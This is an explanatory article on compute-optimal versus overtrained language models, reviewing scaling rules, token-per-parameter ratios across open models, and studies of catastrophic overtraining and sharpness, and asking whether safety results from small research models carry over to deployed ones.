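# Do alignment findings change when models are trained far past compute-optimal?

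## What compute-optimal and overtrained mean, and how long real models are trained

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers (usually billions of them) that training adjusts. Developers train the model in two stages. During pretraining, the network processes a huge body of web pages, books and code, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss measures how badly those probabilities fit the token that comes next, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The resulting base model continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. Those behaviours come mostly from post-training, which covers all later training: on example dialogues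 (instruction tuning), on judgements of which of two answers is better (preference training), and on rewards for completed tasks (reinforcement learning).

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, narrower dataset. Developers fine-tune a base model to make it helpful and safe. Anyone who downloads the weights can also fine-tune the model again, sometimes to remove the safety training. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. It typically rises briefly, stays high or falls slowly for a long stretch, then declines towards zero in a phase called annealing. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training.

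Alignment researchers run many of their experiments on research models, which stand in for the models that companies deploy and can be trained or modified on a modest budget. Research models are usually smaller than deployed models and have often had a different amount of pretraining for their size. If long pretraining changes how a model acquires or loses trained behaviour, a refusal rate or backdoor result from a research model may not hold for a deployed one. Training length is usually measured in tokens per parameter, the number of pretraining tokens divided by the number of parameters.

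### The compute rule and the ratio of 20

The cost of pretraining follows a simple approximation. A model with N parameters and D training tokens needs about

C ≈ 6ND

floating-point operations (FLOPs, single additions or multiplications). Roughly two of the six operations per weight and token go into computing the prediction, and four into working out how each weight should change.

For a fixed C, a developer can train a large model on little data or a small model on a lot. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, looked for the split that gives the lowest loss. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In one of their three methods, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. For every budget, the final loss was lowest at an intermediate size. Smaller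 models had too few parameters, and larger ones ran out of compute before they had processed enough text. All three methods gave nearly the same rule, that parameters and tokens should grow in about equal proportion as compute increases, which keeps the ratio between them roughly constant. The projections were 20.2 billion tokens for a 1-billion-parameter model, 205 billion for 10 billion, and 1.5 trillion for 67 billion, or about 20 tokens per parameter.

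The team then tested the rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training it took the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

Meta has since trained Llama-3-8B far past the compute-optimal point. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model was pretrained on 15T tokens. By the compute rule, that took 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 7.2 × 10²³ FLOPs. A compute-optimal model has D = 20N, so C = 120N², and the same compute gives N ≈ 7.7 × 10¹⁰. Meta could therefore have trained a 77B model on about 1.5T tokens, close to Chinchilla in both size and training data. A compute-optimal 8B model would have stopped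 at 160B tokens, about a ninetieth of what Meta used.

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is a rounded estimate, and its exact value is not reliable. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt that partly reconstructed the original data, challenged the confidence intervals that Hoffmann and colleagues had reported. The best-fitting constants also vary with the dataset and architecture. This uncertainty matters little for the models discussed here, which were trained at tens or hundreds of times that ratio. A model is "overtrained" if it was pretrained well beyond the compute-optimal point, whether or not the extra training made it worse.

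### Why developers go further

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for minimising training loss under a fixed training budget. A company that expects heavy use has another bill to pay, because every token that users send or receive costs about 2N FLOPs. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, put both bills into one sum:

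total compute ≈ 6N·D(training) + 2N·D(inference)

They fixed the quality of the model, measured by its pretraining loss, and looked for the way to reach it that used the least compute across training and inference. Suppose a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal 13B model and expects to serve 2T tokens over its lifetime. Using a 7B model instead saves 2 × (6 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 2.4 × 10²² FLOPs at inference. After subtracting the extra training the 7B model needs to match the 13B model, they estimate a net saving of 1.7 × 10²² FLOPs, or 17%. The saving grows with demand. For the quality of a 30B model and 10T tokens of use, they recommend 13.6B parameters and 2.84 times the data, which saves 28%.

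The strategy works only if small models keep improving as they train on more data. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models of 150M to 6B parameters without repeating any data and found no plateau, with the loss of their 150M model still falling at 10,000 tokens per parameter. Improvement does become slow, though, and slower than scaling formulas fitted to shorter runs predict. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026) gives a rough sense of the returns by comparing three models of about 135M parameters on six tasks. One trained on 13B tokens averaged 0.415, SmolLM-135M with 600B tokens averaged 0.477, and SmolLM2-135M with 2T tokens averaged 0.492. The last model trained on about 150 times as much text as the first and scored less than 0.08 higher, but the comparison is loose because the three also differ in data and method.

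### How long real models train

Developers often use one token count for a whole family of models. According to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained every model in its Pythia suite on 300B tokens, so the ratio of tokens to parameters runs from 25 at 12B parameters to 1,875 at 160M. Alibaba trained all its Qwen3 models on about 36T tokens, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Training began with more than 30T tokens of general text, followed by about 5T of higher-quality text heavy in science and code, and then hundreds of billions of tokens of long documents.

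The table's other token counts come from four sources. *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026) gives 6T for the 7B version of Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI. For the 32B version, the *Olmo 3* (2025) report gives a sixth of Qwen3 32B's token count, which works out to about 6T. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) gives 12T for Google's Gemma 3 12B. The counts for the larger Llama models, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development.

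| Model | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research model for a data-poisoning experiment | 13B | 260B | 20 |
| Chinchilla | 70B | 1.4T | 20 |
| Pythia 12B | 12B | 300B | 25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405B | 15.6T | 39 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 6.9B | 300B | 43 |
| Research model for a data-filtering experiment | 6.9B | 500B | 72 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 32B | about 6T | about 190 |
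| Llama 3 70B | 70B | 15T | 214 |
| OLMo 2 7B, checkpoint at 3T tokens | 7B | 3T | about 430 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 7B | 6T | about 860 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12B | 12T | 1,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 32B | 36T | about 1,100 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8B | 15T | 1,875 |
| Pythia 160M | 160M | 300B | 1,875 |
| TinyLlama | 1.1B | 3T | about 2,700 |
| OLMo-1B | 1B | 3T | about 3,000 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 135M | 2T | about 15,000 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.6B | 36T | about 60,000 |
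| *Mixture-of-experts models* | *total / active* | | *per total / per active* |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671B / 37B | 14.8T | 22 / 400 |
| Kimi K2 | 1T / 32B | 15.5T | 15.5 / 484 |
| 801-30B-A3B | 30B / 3B | 11.8T | about 390 / 3,900 |

Small models have the highest ratios of training tokens to parameters. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) confirms this with a much larger count, covering 257 base models whose developers state both numbers. The median dense model below 1B parameters was trained on about 6,800 tokens per parameter, compared with 1,040 between 1B and 10B and 210 between 10B and 100B.

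A model used in research may therefore have been trained far past compute-optimal. Teams that pretrain their own models usually stay close to the compute-optimal ratio, because every token costs them money. The two research models in the table were trained on 20 and 72 tokens per parameter, and the main runs in *Hyperloop Transformers*, an architecture study, on 50. Teams that download a small open model get one trained on far more. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026), a study of how models encode concepts, includes Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 32B parameters, all trained on 18T tokens. The smallest had 36,000 tokens per parameter. Even Pythia 160M, from an academic suite, has exactly the same ratio of tokens to parameters as Llama-3-8B.

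Large models are unlikely to reach such ratios because both text and compute are limited. A dense 405B model would need about 1,100T tokens to match TinyLlama's ratio, roughly thirty times the 36T used to train Qwen3. So if a safety problem grows with tokens per parameter, experiments on small downloaded models could overstate it for a large deployed model, while experiments on models trained from scratch at 20 tokens per parameter could understate it.

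The ratio of tokens to parameters is ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many parallel subnetworks (experts) and route each token through only a few of them. The total parameter count describes how much the model can store. The active count, which includes only the parameters a given token passes through, determines the compute used and is the N in C ≈ 6ND. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on close to 20 tokens per total parameter but about 400 per active parameter. The smaller 801-30B-A3B, from *No Second Run* (2026), has about 390 per total parameter and 3,900 per active one. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their ratio of 20 to dense models, where the two counts are the same, so it is not a proper benchmark for either count in a mixture-of-experts model. Huang and colleagues put the median mixture-of-experts model at 1,640 tokens per active parameter. By the active count, the gap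 between large deployed models and small research models is much narrower, though it remains for the smallest research models.

The ratio of tokens to parameters is also ambiguous for dense models, though less so. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes one model as having 2.3B "effective" parameters out of 5B in total, the rest being lookup tables for tokens, so its ratio would more than double if only the effective parameters were counted. Token counts also include repeats. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, gives 23.8T training tokens, of which 13.7T are unique, with code appearing 2.3 times on average. Training methods differ too. Google trained Gemma 3 by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the predictions of a larger one, so each token carried more information than in ordinary pretraining. The tenfold differences in the table are therefore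 real, but the twofold ones mean little.

Closed laboratories do not publish the numbers needed to compute the ratio of training tokens to parameters. In the *Gemma 4* report's ranking of leading models, for example, the entry for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has dashes in place of parameter counts. Any statement about how overtrained the strongest deployed models are must therefore be inferred from open models, and open developers now disclose less too. The *Gemma 4* report gives no pretraining token count for its own models, and neither does Qwen's model card for its 9B Qwen3.5 base model. The Decoder reports only Alibaba's statement that Qwen3.5 trained on considerably more data than its predecessor. The ratio is clearly rising among models for which it can be measured. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated in August 2025 that training data per active parameter had grown 3.1-fold a year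 since 2022, and that recent models were trained at 20 times the Chinchilla ratio.

### Three ways to compare a short run with a long one

If a long-trained model loses its refusals faster than a briefly trained one, how to interpret that difference depends on what the two models had in common. Model size and token count together determine compute and, for a given architecture, dataset and training recipe, largely determine loss. Two models trained on different numbers of tokens must therefore also differ in size, compute or loss.

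One approach is to compare models of the same size, such as an 8B model after 160B tokens and an 8B model after 15T. This is the most direct test of longer pretraining. It also takes the least compute, because researchers can use a developer's published checkpoints from a single run. However, the longer-trained model is also more capable, so a change in safety behaviour might come from capability alone.

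Checkpoints from a single run are also hard to compare with finished models, because the learning rate is still high partway through the run, whereas a finished model has had its learning rate annealed, or gradually lowered. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a checkpoint taken early in a long schedule has a higher loss than a model whose schedule ends at that point, and they partly attribute earlier advice to build oversized models to this effect. Springer and colleagues, who found that more pretraining can leave a model worse after fine-tuning, acknowledge the same confound in their tests on public checkpoints. They removed it in a separate experiment by pretraining small models from scratch and annealing each model's learning rate to zero.

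A **same-compute** comparison sets the 8B model trained on 15T tokens against the 77B model trained on 1.5T. A developer with a fixed compute budget has to make this choice, but model size changes along with training length. Gopher and Chinchilla are such a pair. Hoffmann and colleagues scored 25,000 unprompted Chinchilla samples for toxicity with an automatic classifier. The mean was 0.087, against 0.081 for Gopher, a difference they call negligible. This is direct evidence, but it covers only one safety outcome, in base models, over a range of about 1 to 20 tokens per parameter, which ends where overtraining begins.

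The 7B and 13B models in the example from Sardana and colleagues have the same pretraining loss, because the smaller one trains for longer until it predicts text as well as the larger. In their experiments, loss closely tracked average benchmark performance, so two such models should be about equally capable. A difference in how they retain refusals or learn a backdoor would therefore be hard to attribute to general ability, though it could still come from model size.

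Comparing models of different sizes within a family fits none of the three. Pythia 160M has about 1/75 as many parameters as Pythia 12B and was trained on about 75 times as many tokens per parameter. A trend across the suite could be an effect of size or of tokens per parameter, and the two can't be separated using the finished models alone.

### Overtraining and excess fine-tuning

Some papers use "overtraining" to mean fine-tuning that continues after the model has learned the target task, which is more clearly called excess fine-tuning. TinyLlama after a few steps of safety training is heavily overtrained with no excess fine-tuning, while a 13B model pretrained on 260B tokens and then fine-tuned for fifty passes over a hundred examples has excess fine-tuning without being overtrained. Those fifty passes also risk overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse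 on new text. The overtrained base models above did not overfit, since their predictions kept improving.

An experiment can easily confuse the effects of longer pretraining with those of excess fine-tuning. If a researcher fine-tunes every checkpoint for the same number of steps, and the long-trained checkpoint learns the new task sooner, the remaining steps are excess fine-tuning for that checkpoint alone. Any damage from those steps will look like an effect of pretraining length. Researchers can avoid this by stopping each model once it reaches the same score on the new task. As a partial precaution in their tests on public checkpoints, Springer and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each checkpoint and kept the version that did best on the fine-tuning task.

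## OLMo-1B: more pretraining, worse fine-tuned model

More pretraining makes a better base model, but most people use a model only after fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues tested whether the improvement survives fine-tuning by taking checkpoints from different points in one pretraining run and fine-tuning each in the same way. For OLMo-1B, a small open model, the checkpoint pretrained on 3T tokens performed worse after instruction tuning than the one pretrained on 2.3T.

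The paper describes the result with two terms. Progressive sensitivity means that a change of fixed size to the weights does more damage the longer the pretraining has run. Catastrophic overtraining means that this damage has outgrown the benefit of the extra pretraining, so the modified model gets worse. A model can show progressive sensitivity without catastrophic overtraining. For example, if another trillion tokens improves a base model by five points, but fine-tuning then takes away two more points than before, the fine-tuned model is still three points better. The turning point is the token count beyond which more pretraining makes the modified model worse.

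### Fine-tuning public checkpoints

The first experiments used three models whose developers had released intermediate checkpoints: OLMo-1B and OLMo-2-7B from the Allen Institute for AI, and Amber, a 7B model from the open-source project LLM360. The team chose six checkpoints of each. The table also lists the much smaller models that the team pretrained for a second set of experiments.

| Model | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per parameter |
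|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 1B | 41B to 3.1T | 41 to 3,100 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 7B | 80B to 3.9T | 11 to 560 |
| Amber | 7B | 120B to 1.3T | 17 to 190 |
| Own model, 15M | 15M | 4B to 128B | 270 to 8,500 |
| Own model, 30M | 30M | 4B to 128B | 130 to 4,300 |
| Own model, 90M | 90M | 4B to 128B | 44 to 1,400 |

The team fine-tuned each public checkpoint separately on three kinds of data. Anthropic-HH pairs about 180,000 instructions with a preferred and a rejected reply, and the team trained on only the preferred replies. They also drew 200,000 examples from TULU, a mixture of instruction data. LLaVA, a method for teaching a language model to answer questions about images, first trains a connector between a vision model and the language model, then fine-tunes the language model as well.

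For instruction tuning, the team tried seven learning rates on each checkpoint and kept the one with the best AlpacaEval score. On this benchmark, a language model, here Llama-3-70B-Instruct, judges whether a model's replies to instructions are better than a reference model's. Models this small almost never beat the usual reference, GPT-4, so the team used one of its own fine-tuned models instead. The scores are therefore comparable only between checkpoints of one model tuned on one dataset. The team also ran standard tests of reasoning and common sense, including ARC, PIQA and HellaSwag, to measure how much general ability the models kept.

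Before fine-tuning, OLMo-1B kept improving on all of these tests as pretraining went on. After tuning on Anthropic-HH, the 3T checkpoint scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3T checkpoint on AlpacaEval and about 2% lower on ARC. That put it roughly level with the 1.5T checkpoint, so on these measures the second half of pretraining brought no benefit after tuning. The team places the turning point at about 2.5T tokens for both Anthropic-HH and TULU. After training on images, scores on the vision tasks did not fall, but scores on some of the language benchmarks did, and on PIQA the loss outweighed the gain from extra pretraining.

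The evidence for a turning point at 2.5T tokens is limited. The last three OLMo-1B checkpoints are at 1.9T, 2.4T and 3.1T tokens, so the decline depends heavily on the final one. The team repeated the fine-tuning three times, but all the checkpoints come from a single pretraining run. The learning rate had also fallen further by the later checkpoints, which should put the earlier ones at a disadvantage and hide some of the decline. But *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) attributes the fragility to the falling learning rate. If so, the number of tokens may not be the direct cause.

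The 7B OLMo model showed no turning point up to 3T tokens. OLMo-1B turned at 2.5T, so the token count alone probably does not decide when the decline begins, although the two models also differ in data and training recipe. In tokens per parameter, the 7B model was still far below OLMo-1B's turning point of about 2,500, which a 7B model would reach only after 17.5T tokens. One would therefore expect the null result if the ratio matters, and equally if larger models are more robust. Amber provides even less evidence on this question, because its last checkpoint has only 190 tokens per parameter and the team names no turning point for it.

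Springer and colleagues made more modest claims in the later version of their paper. In the abstract of an early workshop version, they called catastrophic overtraining "both fundamental and universal", words they omitted from the abstract of the conference paper. But the conference paper also leaves out the passage that gives the 2.5T turning point and the null result at 7B, so someone who reads only that version could easily miss that the effect did not appear in the larger model.

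None of these experiments measured safety. The "HH" in Anthropic-HH stands for helpful and harmless, but Springer and colleagues used the dataset only as a source of replies to imitate, and AlpacaEval judges the general quality of a reply. The paper and its appendices report no refusal rates or harmlessness scores. A model that scores 3% lower on AlpacaEval could therefore refuse harmful requests more often, less often or equally often. The benchmarks also test abilities that come from pretraining, whereas refusals come mostly from post-training. Whether longer pretraining makes refusals easier to remove is a separate question, and testing it would require removing the safety training from a model that already has it.

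### Small models with the learning rate annealed to zero

The team's own models avoid the learning-rate problem because they are fully annealed. The team trained them on C4, a collection of filtered web text, using three model sizes (15M, 30M and 90M parameters, not counting embeddings) and six training lengths, doubling from 4B to 128B tokens.

The main measure was perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a guess among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. If perplexity on C4 rises after a modification, the model has lost some of what it learned in pretraining.

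The simplest modification involved no training at all. The team added a random number to every weight:

θ̃ = θ + ε,  with ε drawn from N(0, γ²Σ)

θ is the pretrained weights, and γ is the strength of the noise, which ranged from 0.0025 to 0.04. Σ scales the noise in each layer to the typical magnitude of that layer's weights before pretraining. Models of the same size start with weights of the same typical magnitude, so for a given γ they received equally strong noise however long they had trained.

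At every noise level, adding noise to the weights raised perplexity more the longer the model had trained. The noise is unrelated to any task, so this result can't come from a fine-tuning dataset that happens to suit some checkpoints better than others. As training continued, perplexity after the noise first fell, because the base model was improving faster than it was becoming fragile, and later rose as the damage became greater than the improvement. With stronger noise, perplexity started rising after fewer training tokens. The turning point therefore depends on the size of the change to the weights, and a model can be past it for a large change but still well short of it for a small one.

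Fine-tuning, unlike noise, moves the weights in particular directions, so the team repeated the test with ten datasets, including sentiment classification, school mathematics (GSM8K) and Python code (StarCoder). They first held the learning rate fixed across training lengths to change every model by a similar amount, then checked how far the weights had moved. The distance was roughly proportional to the learning rate and roughly independent of pretraining length. Much as with noise, C4 perplexity rose more after longer pretraining, even though the weights moved about as far, and at high learning rates its final value fell and then rose as pretraining lengthened. On some datasets, perplexity on the fine-tuning task itself also followed this U-shaped pattern.

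A fixed learning rate is unrealistic, because developers tune it. In the last version of the experiment, the team searched a grid of 27 learning rates and kept the one that worked best on held-out examples of the new task. A lower rate moves the weights less, which can make up for greater sensitivity, but too low a rate leaves the new task unlearned. The outcome depends on how the best rate changes as pretraining gets longer. Springer and colleagues sketch three possibilities:

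| Best fine-tuning rate as pretraining lengthens | Performance on the new task | Performance on pretraining text |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | Eventually gets worse | Eventually gets worse |
| Falls slowly | Keeps improving | Eventually gets worse |
| Falls quickly | Keeps improving | Keeps improving |

Results for the 30M model varied between datasets even after tuning. C4 perplexity eventually rose with longer pretraining for GSM8K, StarCoder, a film-review dataset (MR) and a test of whether one sentence follows from another (RTE). Perplexity on the new task eventually rose for RTE and a question-classification dataset (TREC). For SIQA, which tests social common sense, neither rose. The three possibilities are a useful guide, but they don't cover TREC, where the model got worse at the new task without getting worse on pretraining text.

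A developer can also choose a learning rate below the best one, which preserves more of the pretrained ability but teaches less of the new task. If that task is refusing harmful requests, developers who want to protect benchmark scores might use gentler safety training on longer-trained models. This is an inference from the capability results, and the team did not test it.

These experiments remove the learning-rate confound, but their largest model has about a ninetieth of the parameters of Llama-3-8B. All of the models are also past the compute-optimal ratio. The least-trained one is at 44 tokens per parameter, and most are in the hundreds or thousands, so estimating how a model trained at 20 tokens per parameter would respond requires extrapolating the curves.

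### A linear model of progressive sensitivity

Springer and colleagues also analysed a network simple enough for exact calculation. It has two layers and no nonlinear steps, so it just multiplies its input by one matrix, W₂, and then by another, W₁. Pretraining teaches it to reproduce the effect of a fixed d × d matrix A. The loss is the sum of squared differences between the entries of W₁W₂ and those of A:

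L = ‖W₁W₂ − A‖²

The matrix A stretches its input by a different factor along each of d perpendicular directions. These factors are its singular values, σ₁ > σ₂ > … > σ_d, and in the theory each one is a feature to learn. Earlier mathematical work had shown that if the weights start close to zero, such a network learns its features one at a time, from largest to smallest. In this setting, a network pretrained for longer has learned more features. Feature n adds σₙ² to the loss until the network learns it.

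Adding independent random noise with standard deviation γ to every entry of both matrices raises the expected loss. A learned feature of size σₙ has a weight of √σₙ in each layer, so the product of the two weights is σₙ. Each weight multiplies the noise in the other layer, which adds dγ²σₙ to the expected loss, for a total of 2dγ²σₙ. Before the network learns the feature, both weights are zero and add nothing. The noise in one layer also multiplies the noise in the other, but this term is the same throughout training, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

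Learning feature n therefore changes the expected loss of the noisy network by

2dγ²σₙ − σₙ² = (2dγ² − σₙ)σₙ

The sign of the net change in loss depends on whether σₙ is above or below 2dγ². With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, the threshold is 2 × 100 × 0.0025 = 0.5. Learning a feature of size 0.8 removes 0.64 from the loss and adds 0.40 through noise, for a net change of (0.5 − 0.8) × 0.8 = −0.24, so it helps even in the noisy network. Learning a feature of size 0.3 removes only 0.09 and adds 0.15, a net change of (0.5 − 0.3) × 0.3 = +0.06, so the noisy network would do better without it.

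The network learns large features first, so the loss falls until the network reaches features smaller than the threshold of 0.5. Learning each of those raises the loss, which reproduces the U-shaped curve. Stronger noise raises the threshold, so the turning point comes earlier. With γ = 0.1 the threshold is 2, and learning even the feature of size 0.8 raises the noisy network's loss. With γ = 0.025 the threshold is 0.125, and learning the feature of size 0.3 lowers the loss. If the smallest feature is larger than the threshold, there is no turning point. Springer and colleagues call catastrophic overtraining inevitable in this setting, but they mean when the noise is strong enough relative to the smallest features.

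In the theory, fine-tuning is a second task with the same directions but different stretching factors. It shifts each learned feature from its old size, σ(pre), to a new one, σ(ft). Unlearned features stay at zero because their weights are zero in both layers, so they get no gradient. Each learned feature therefore adds (σ(ft) − σ(pre))² to the pretraining loss. This amount is never negative, so the damage from fine-tuning can only grow as the network learns more features, an effect called progressive sensitivity.

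Catastrophic overtraining occurs only when the damage to a feature exceeds the σ(pre)² that the network gained by learning it, which happens when σ(ft) is more than twice σ(pre). Suppose a feature learned late in pretraining has size 0.3. If fine-tuning raises it to 0.9, the damage is 0.36 and the original gain only 0.09, so the extra pretraining does net harm. If fine-tuning raises it to 0.5, the damage is only 0.04 and the extra pretraining still helps. In this model, longer pretraining does harm only when the new task requires large changes to the features learned last.

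A penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights reduces the damage. At strength λ, each learned feature settles at a weighted average of its fine-tuned and pretrained sizes, (σ(ft) + λσ(pre)) / (1 + λ). If a feature would otherwise grow from 0.3 to 0.9, a penalty of λ = 2 stops it at 0.5. The damage drops from 0.36 to 0.04, but the feature is 0.4 short of the size required for the new task. Lowering the learning rate in the small language models involved the same trade-off.

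The proof shows that a very simple mechanism is enough to produce the pattern, but not that language models work this way. Language models are not linear, they may not learn separate features in a neat order, and a real fine-tuning task may not use the same directions as pretraining.

### Later tests of the effect

In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), who include part of the same group, repeated the small-model experiments with a stricter comparison. They pretrained models of 20M, 60M and 150M parameters on 4B to 192B tokens and fine-tuned them on five datasets. To guard against excess fine-tuning, they set a target loss on the new task and, among the runs that reached it, chose the one that had forgotten least. With the standard optimiser, sensitivity again increased with training length. On code, music and mathematics data,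 the 60M model eventually reached a point where better base models gave worse results after fine-tuning. A different optimiser, which steers pretraining towards regions where the loss is flatter, delayed that point.

In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) provide independent evidence from larger models. They criticise the use of unannealed intermediate checkpoints, and they annealed every model fully. They pretrained their 1B models on 20B to 320B tokens, so the series starts at the compute-optimal ratio, unlike the experiments of Springer and colleagues. They then trained each model on another 50B tokens, mostly mathematics, followed by supervised fine-tuning on mathematics problems and, in one set of runs, reinforcement learning.

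Most of the benefit of longer pretraining came by 80B tokens. With answers chosen by majority vote over 16 attempts, the fine-tuned models' accuracy on mathematics rose from about 8% at 20B tokens to 14.1% at 80B, but only to 16.1% at 320B. On code, logic, tables and common sense, which the fine-tuning did not cover, some scores fell between 160B and 320B tokens. Majority-vote accuracy dropped from 25.6% to 24.8% for models trained with supervised fine-tuning, and from 31.6% to 29.9% for models trained with reinforcement learning. Springer and colleagues had left reinforcement learning to future work, so that result is new.

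These declines are small and depend on the measure. When each model gave one answer with no random sampling, accuracy on the same four subjects rose from 23.8% to 25.3% after supervised fine-tuning. The decline begins between 160 and 320 tokens per parameter, far earlier than in OLMo-1B, possibly because 50B tokens of further training changes a model much more than ordinary instruction tuning does, and larger changes have earlier turning points. Qi and colleagues did not test this explanation. Their results are good evidence that the returns to longer pretraining shrink, but weaker evidence that they become negative.

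*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) offers partial support using a different measure. It tests whether fine-tuning runs from the same checkpoint still reach similar solutions after one is slightly disturbed. For OLMo checkpoints fine-tuned on GSM8K, longer pretraining could make the outcome less stable. This is consistent with greater sensitivity, but it doesn't show that the model is worse, because two runs can reach different solutions that are equally good.

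In the most direct check on the original finding, a separate group fine-tuned OLMo-1B checkpoints on Anthropic-HH and TULU, with three learning rates and three repeats (Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2026, *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*). Ordinary fine-tuning again gave worse results from later checkpoints, which confirms that the decline does not depend on one team's fine-tuning code. The experiment can't show whether the decline comes from the number of pretraining tokens or the falling pretraining learning rate, because the checkpoints come from the same model.

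Patil and colleagues then changed how fine-tuning begins. Ordinary fine-tuning switches abruptly from web text to instruction data. Their alternative blends the two losses:

L = (1 − α)·L(pretraining) + α·L(instruction tuning)

The gradual transition raises α from 0 to 1 over the first part of fine-tuning, which phases out the pretraining data. Replay instead mixes in a fixed share of pretraining text throughout fine-tuning. Both methods reduced the damage from long pretraining. With the gradual transition, performance held steady or improved at later checkpoints, and the best result on TULU came from the last one. The 3T checkpoint could therefore still make a better instruction-tuned model than earlier checkpoints if the fine-tuning method were changed.

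Comparisons between research models and deployed ones need to account for whether fine-tuning included pretraining data. Patil and colleagues point out that OpenAI mixed in pretraining data to limit the loss of capabilities when it trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. A developer that does the same may avoid much of the decline caused by fine-tuning the same checkpoint without that data. Someone who downloads the finished weights and fine-tunes them on a narrow dataset, perhaps to remove the safety training, will often switch abruptly to the new data, with no pretraining data mixed in.

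## Why long-trained models forget more: learning-rate decay and sharpness

OLMo-1B's later checkpoints had been trained on more tokens and had reached a lower learning rate, and either could explain why they did worse after fine-tuning. If the extra tokens are the cause, every heavily overtrained model should be fragile, and the obvious remedy is to stop pretraining earlier. If the learning-rate decay is the cause, two models with the same number of tokens per parameter can differ a lot in fragility, and a developer could train on just as many tokens but change the learning-rate schedule.

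### Sharpness and the cost of moving the weights

Pretraining leaves a model near a low point of the loss, and sharpness is how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from that point. The sharper the low point, the less the weights can move before the model's predictions get noticeably worse. The Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives usually written H, gives the curvature of the loss in every direction. Some researchers define sharpness as the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, which is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. Others use its trace, which adds up the curvature over all the weights.

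The learning rate limits how sharp a region training can settle in. Take a single weight x with loss ½hx², where h is the curvature. The gradient is hx, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η replaces x with

x − ηhx = (1 − ηh)x

If h is below 2/η, the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1, and x moves towards the minimum. If h is above 2/η, every step overshoots the minimum and ends further from it than it began. In earlier experiments on neural networks, sharpness tended to climb during training until it reached about 2/η and then hover there, which is called the edge of stability. Lowering the learning rate raises this limit, so sharpness can grow further during annealing. Language models may not follow the rule exactly, because they train on noisy gradients, usually see each text once, and use optimisers that rescale the step for each weight.

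Watts and colleagues connect sharpness to forgetting with a standard approximation. Near the end of pretraining the slope of the loss is close to zero, so what remains is the curvature term:

increase in pretraining loss ≈ ½ ΔᵀHΔ = ½ ‖Δ‖² κ

Δ is the total change that fine-tuning makes to the weights, ‖Δ‖ is its length, and κ is the curvature along its direction.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model trains at a learning rate of η = 0.05. The ceiling on curvature is 2/0.05 = 40. If fine-tuning then moves the weights a distance of 0.05 in a direction with that curvature, the pretraining loss rises by ½ × 0.0025 × 40 = 0.05. If the developer first anneals the learning rate to 0.005, the ceiling rises to 400, and if the curvature reaches that ceiling, the same update raises the loss by 0.5. To keep the increase at 0.05, the update would have to be about 3.2 times shorter. In a direction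 where the curvature is only 2, the original update would raise the loss by just 0.0025.

Watts and colleagues checked the approximation on 60M models fine-tuned on StarCoder. It usually overestimated the forgetting, so it works better as a rough upper limit than as a prediction. It also became less accurate with more pretraining tokens and higher fine-tuning learning rates, so it is least reliable for models trained far past compute-optimal, which matter most here. But the curvature they measured along the fine-tuning direction rose with the number of pretraining tokens, as the explanation requires.

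The formula describes damage to the pretraining loss. One could write the same formula for a model's loss on refusals, but it would need the curvature of that loss, which the studies below did not measure.

### Forgetting jumps when the pretraining learning rate falls

In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion first fine-tuned four 1B models (OLMo, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3) on Anthropic-HH at a range of learning rates and compared runs at the same training loss on that data. The models fine-tuned at higher rates scored lower on six tests of general ability.

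The team also measured how far each model's representations had rotated from the base model's. Within a single step, the rotation grew roughly in proportion to the step size, but each further increase in step size reduced the loss by a smaller additional amount. Larger steps therefore change the model more for the same reduction in loss. Starting from later pretraining checkpoints, with the fine-tuning learning rate held fixed, appeared to affect each step in the same way as raising the rate.

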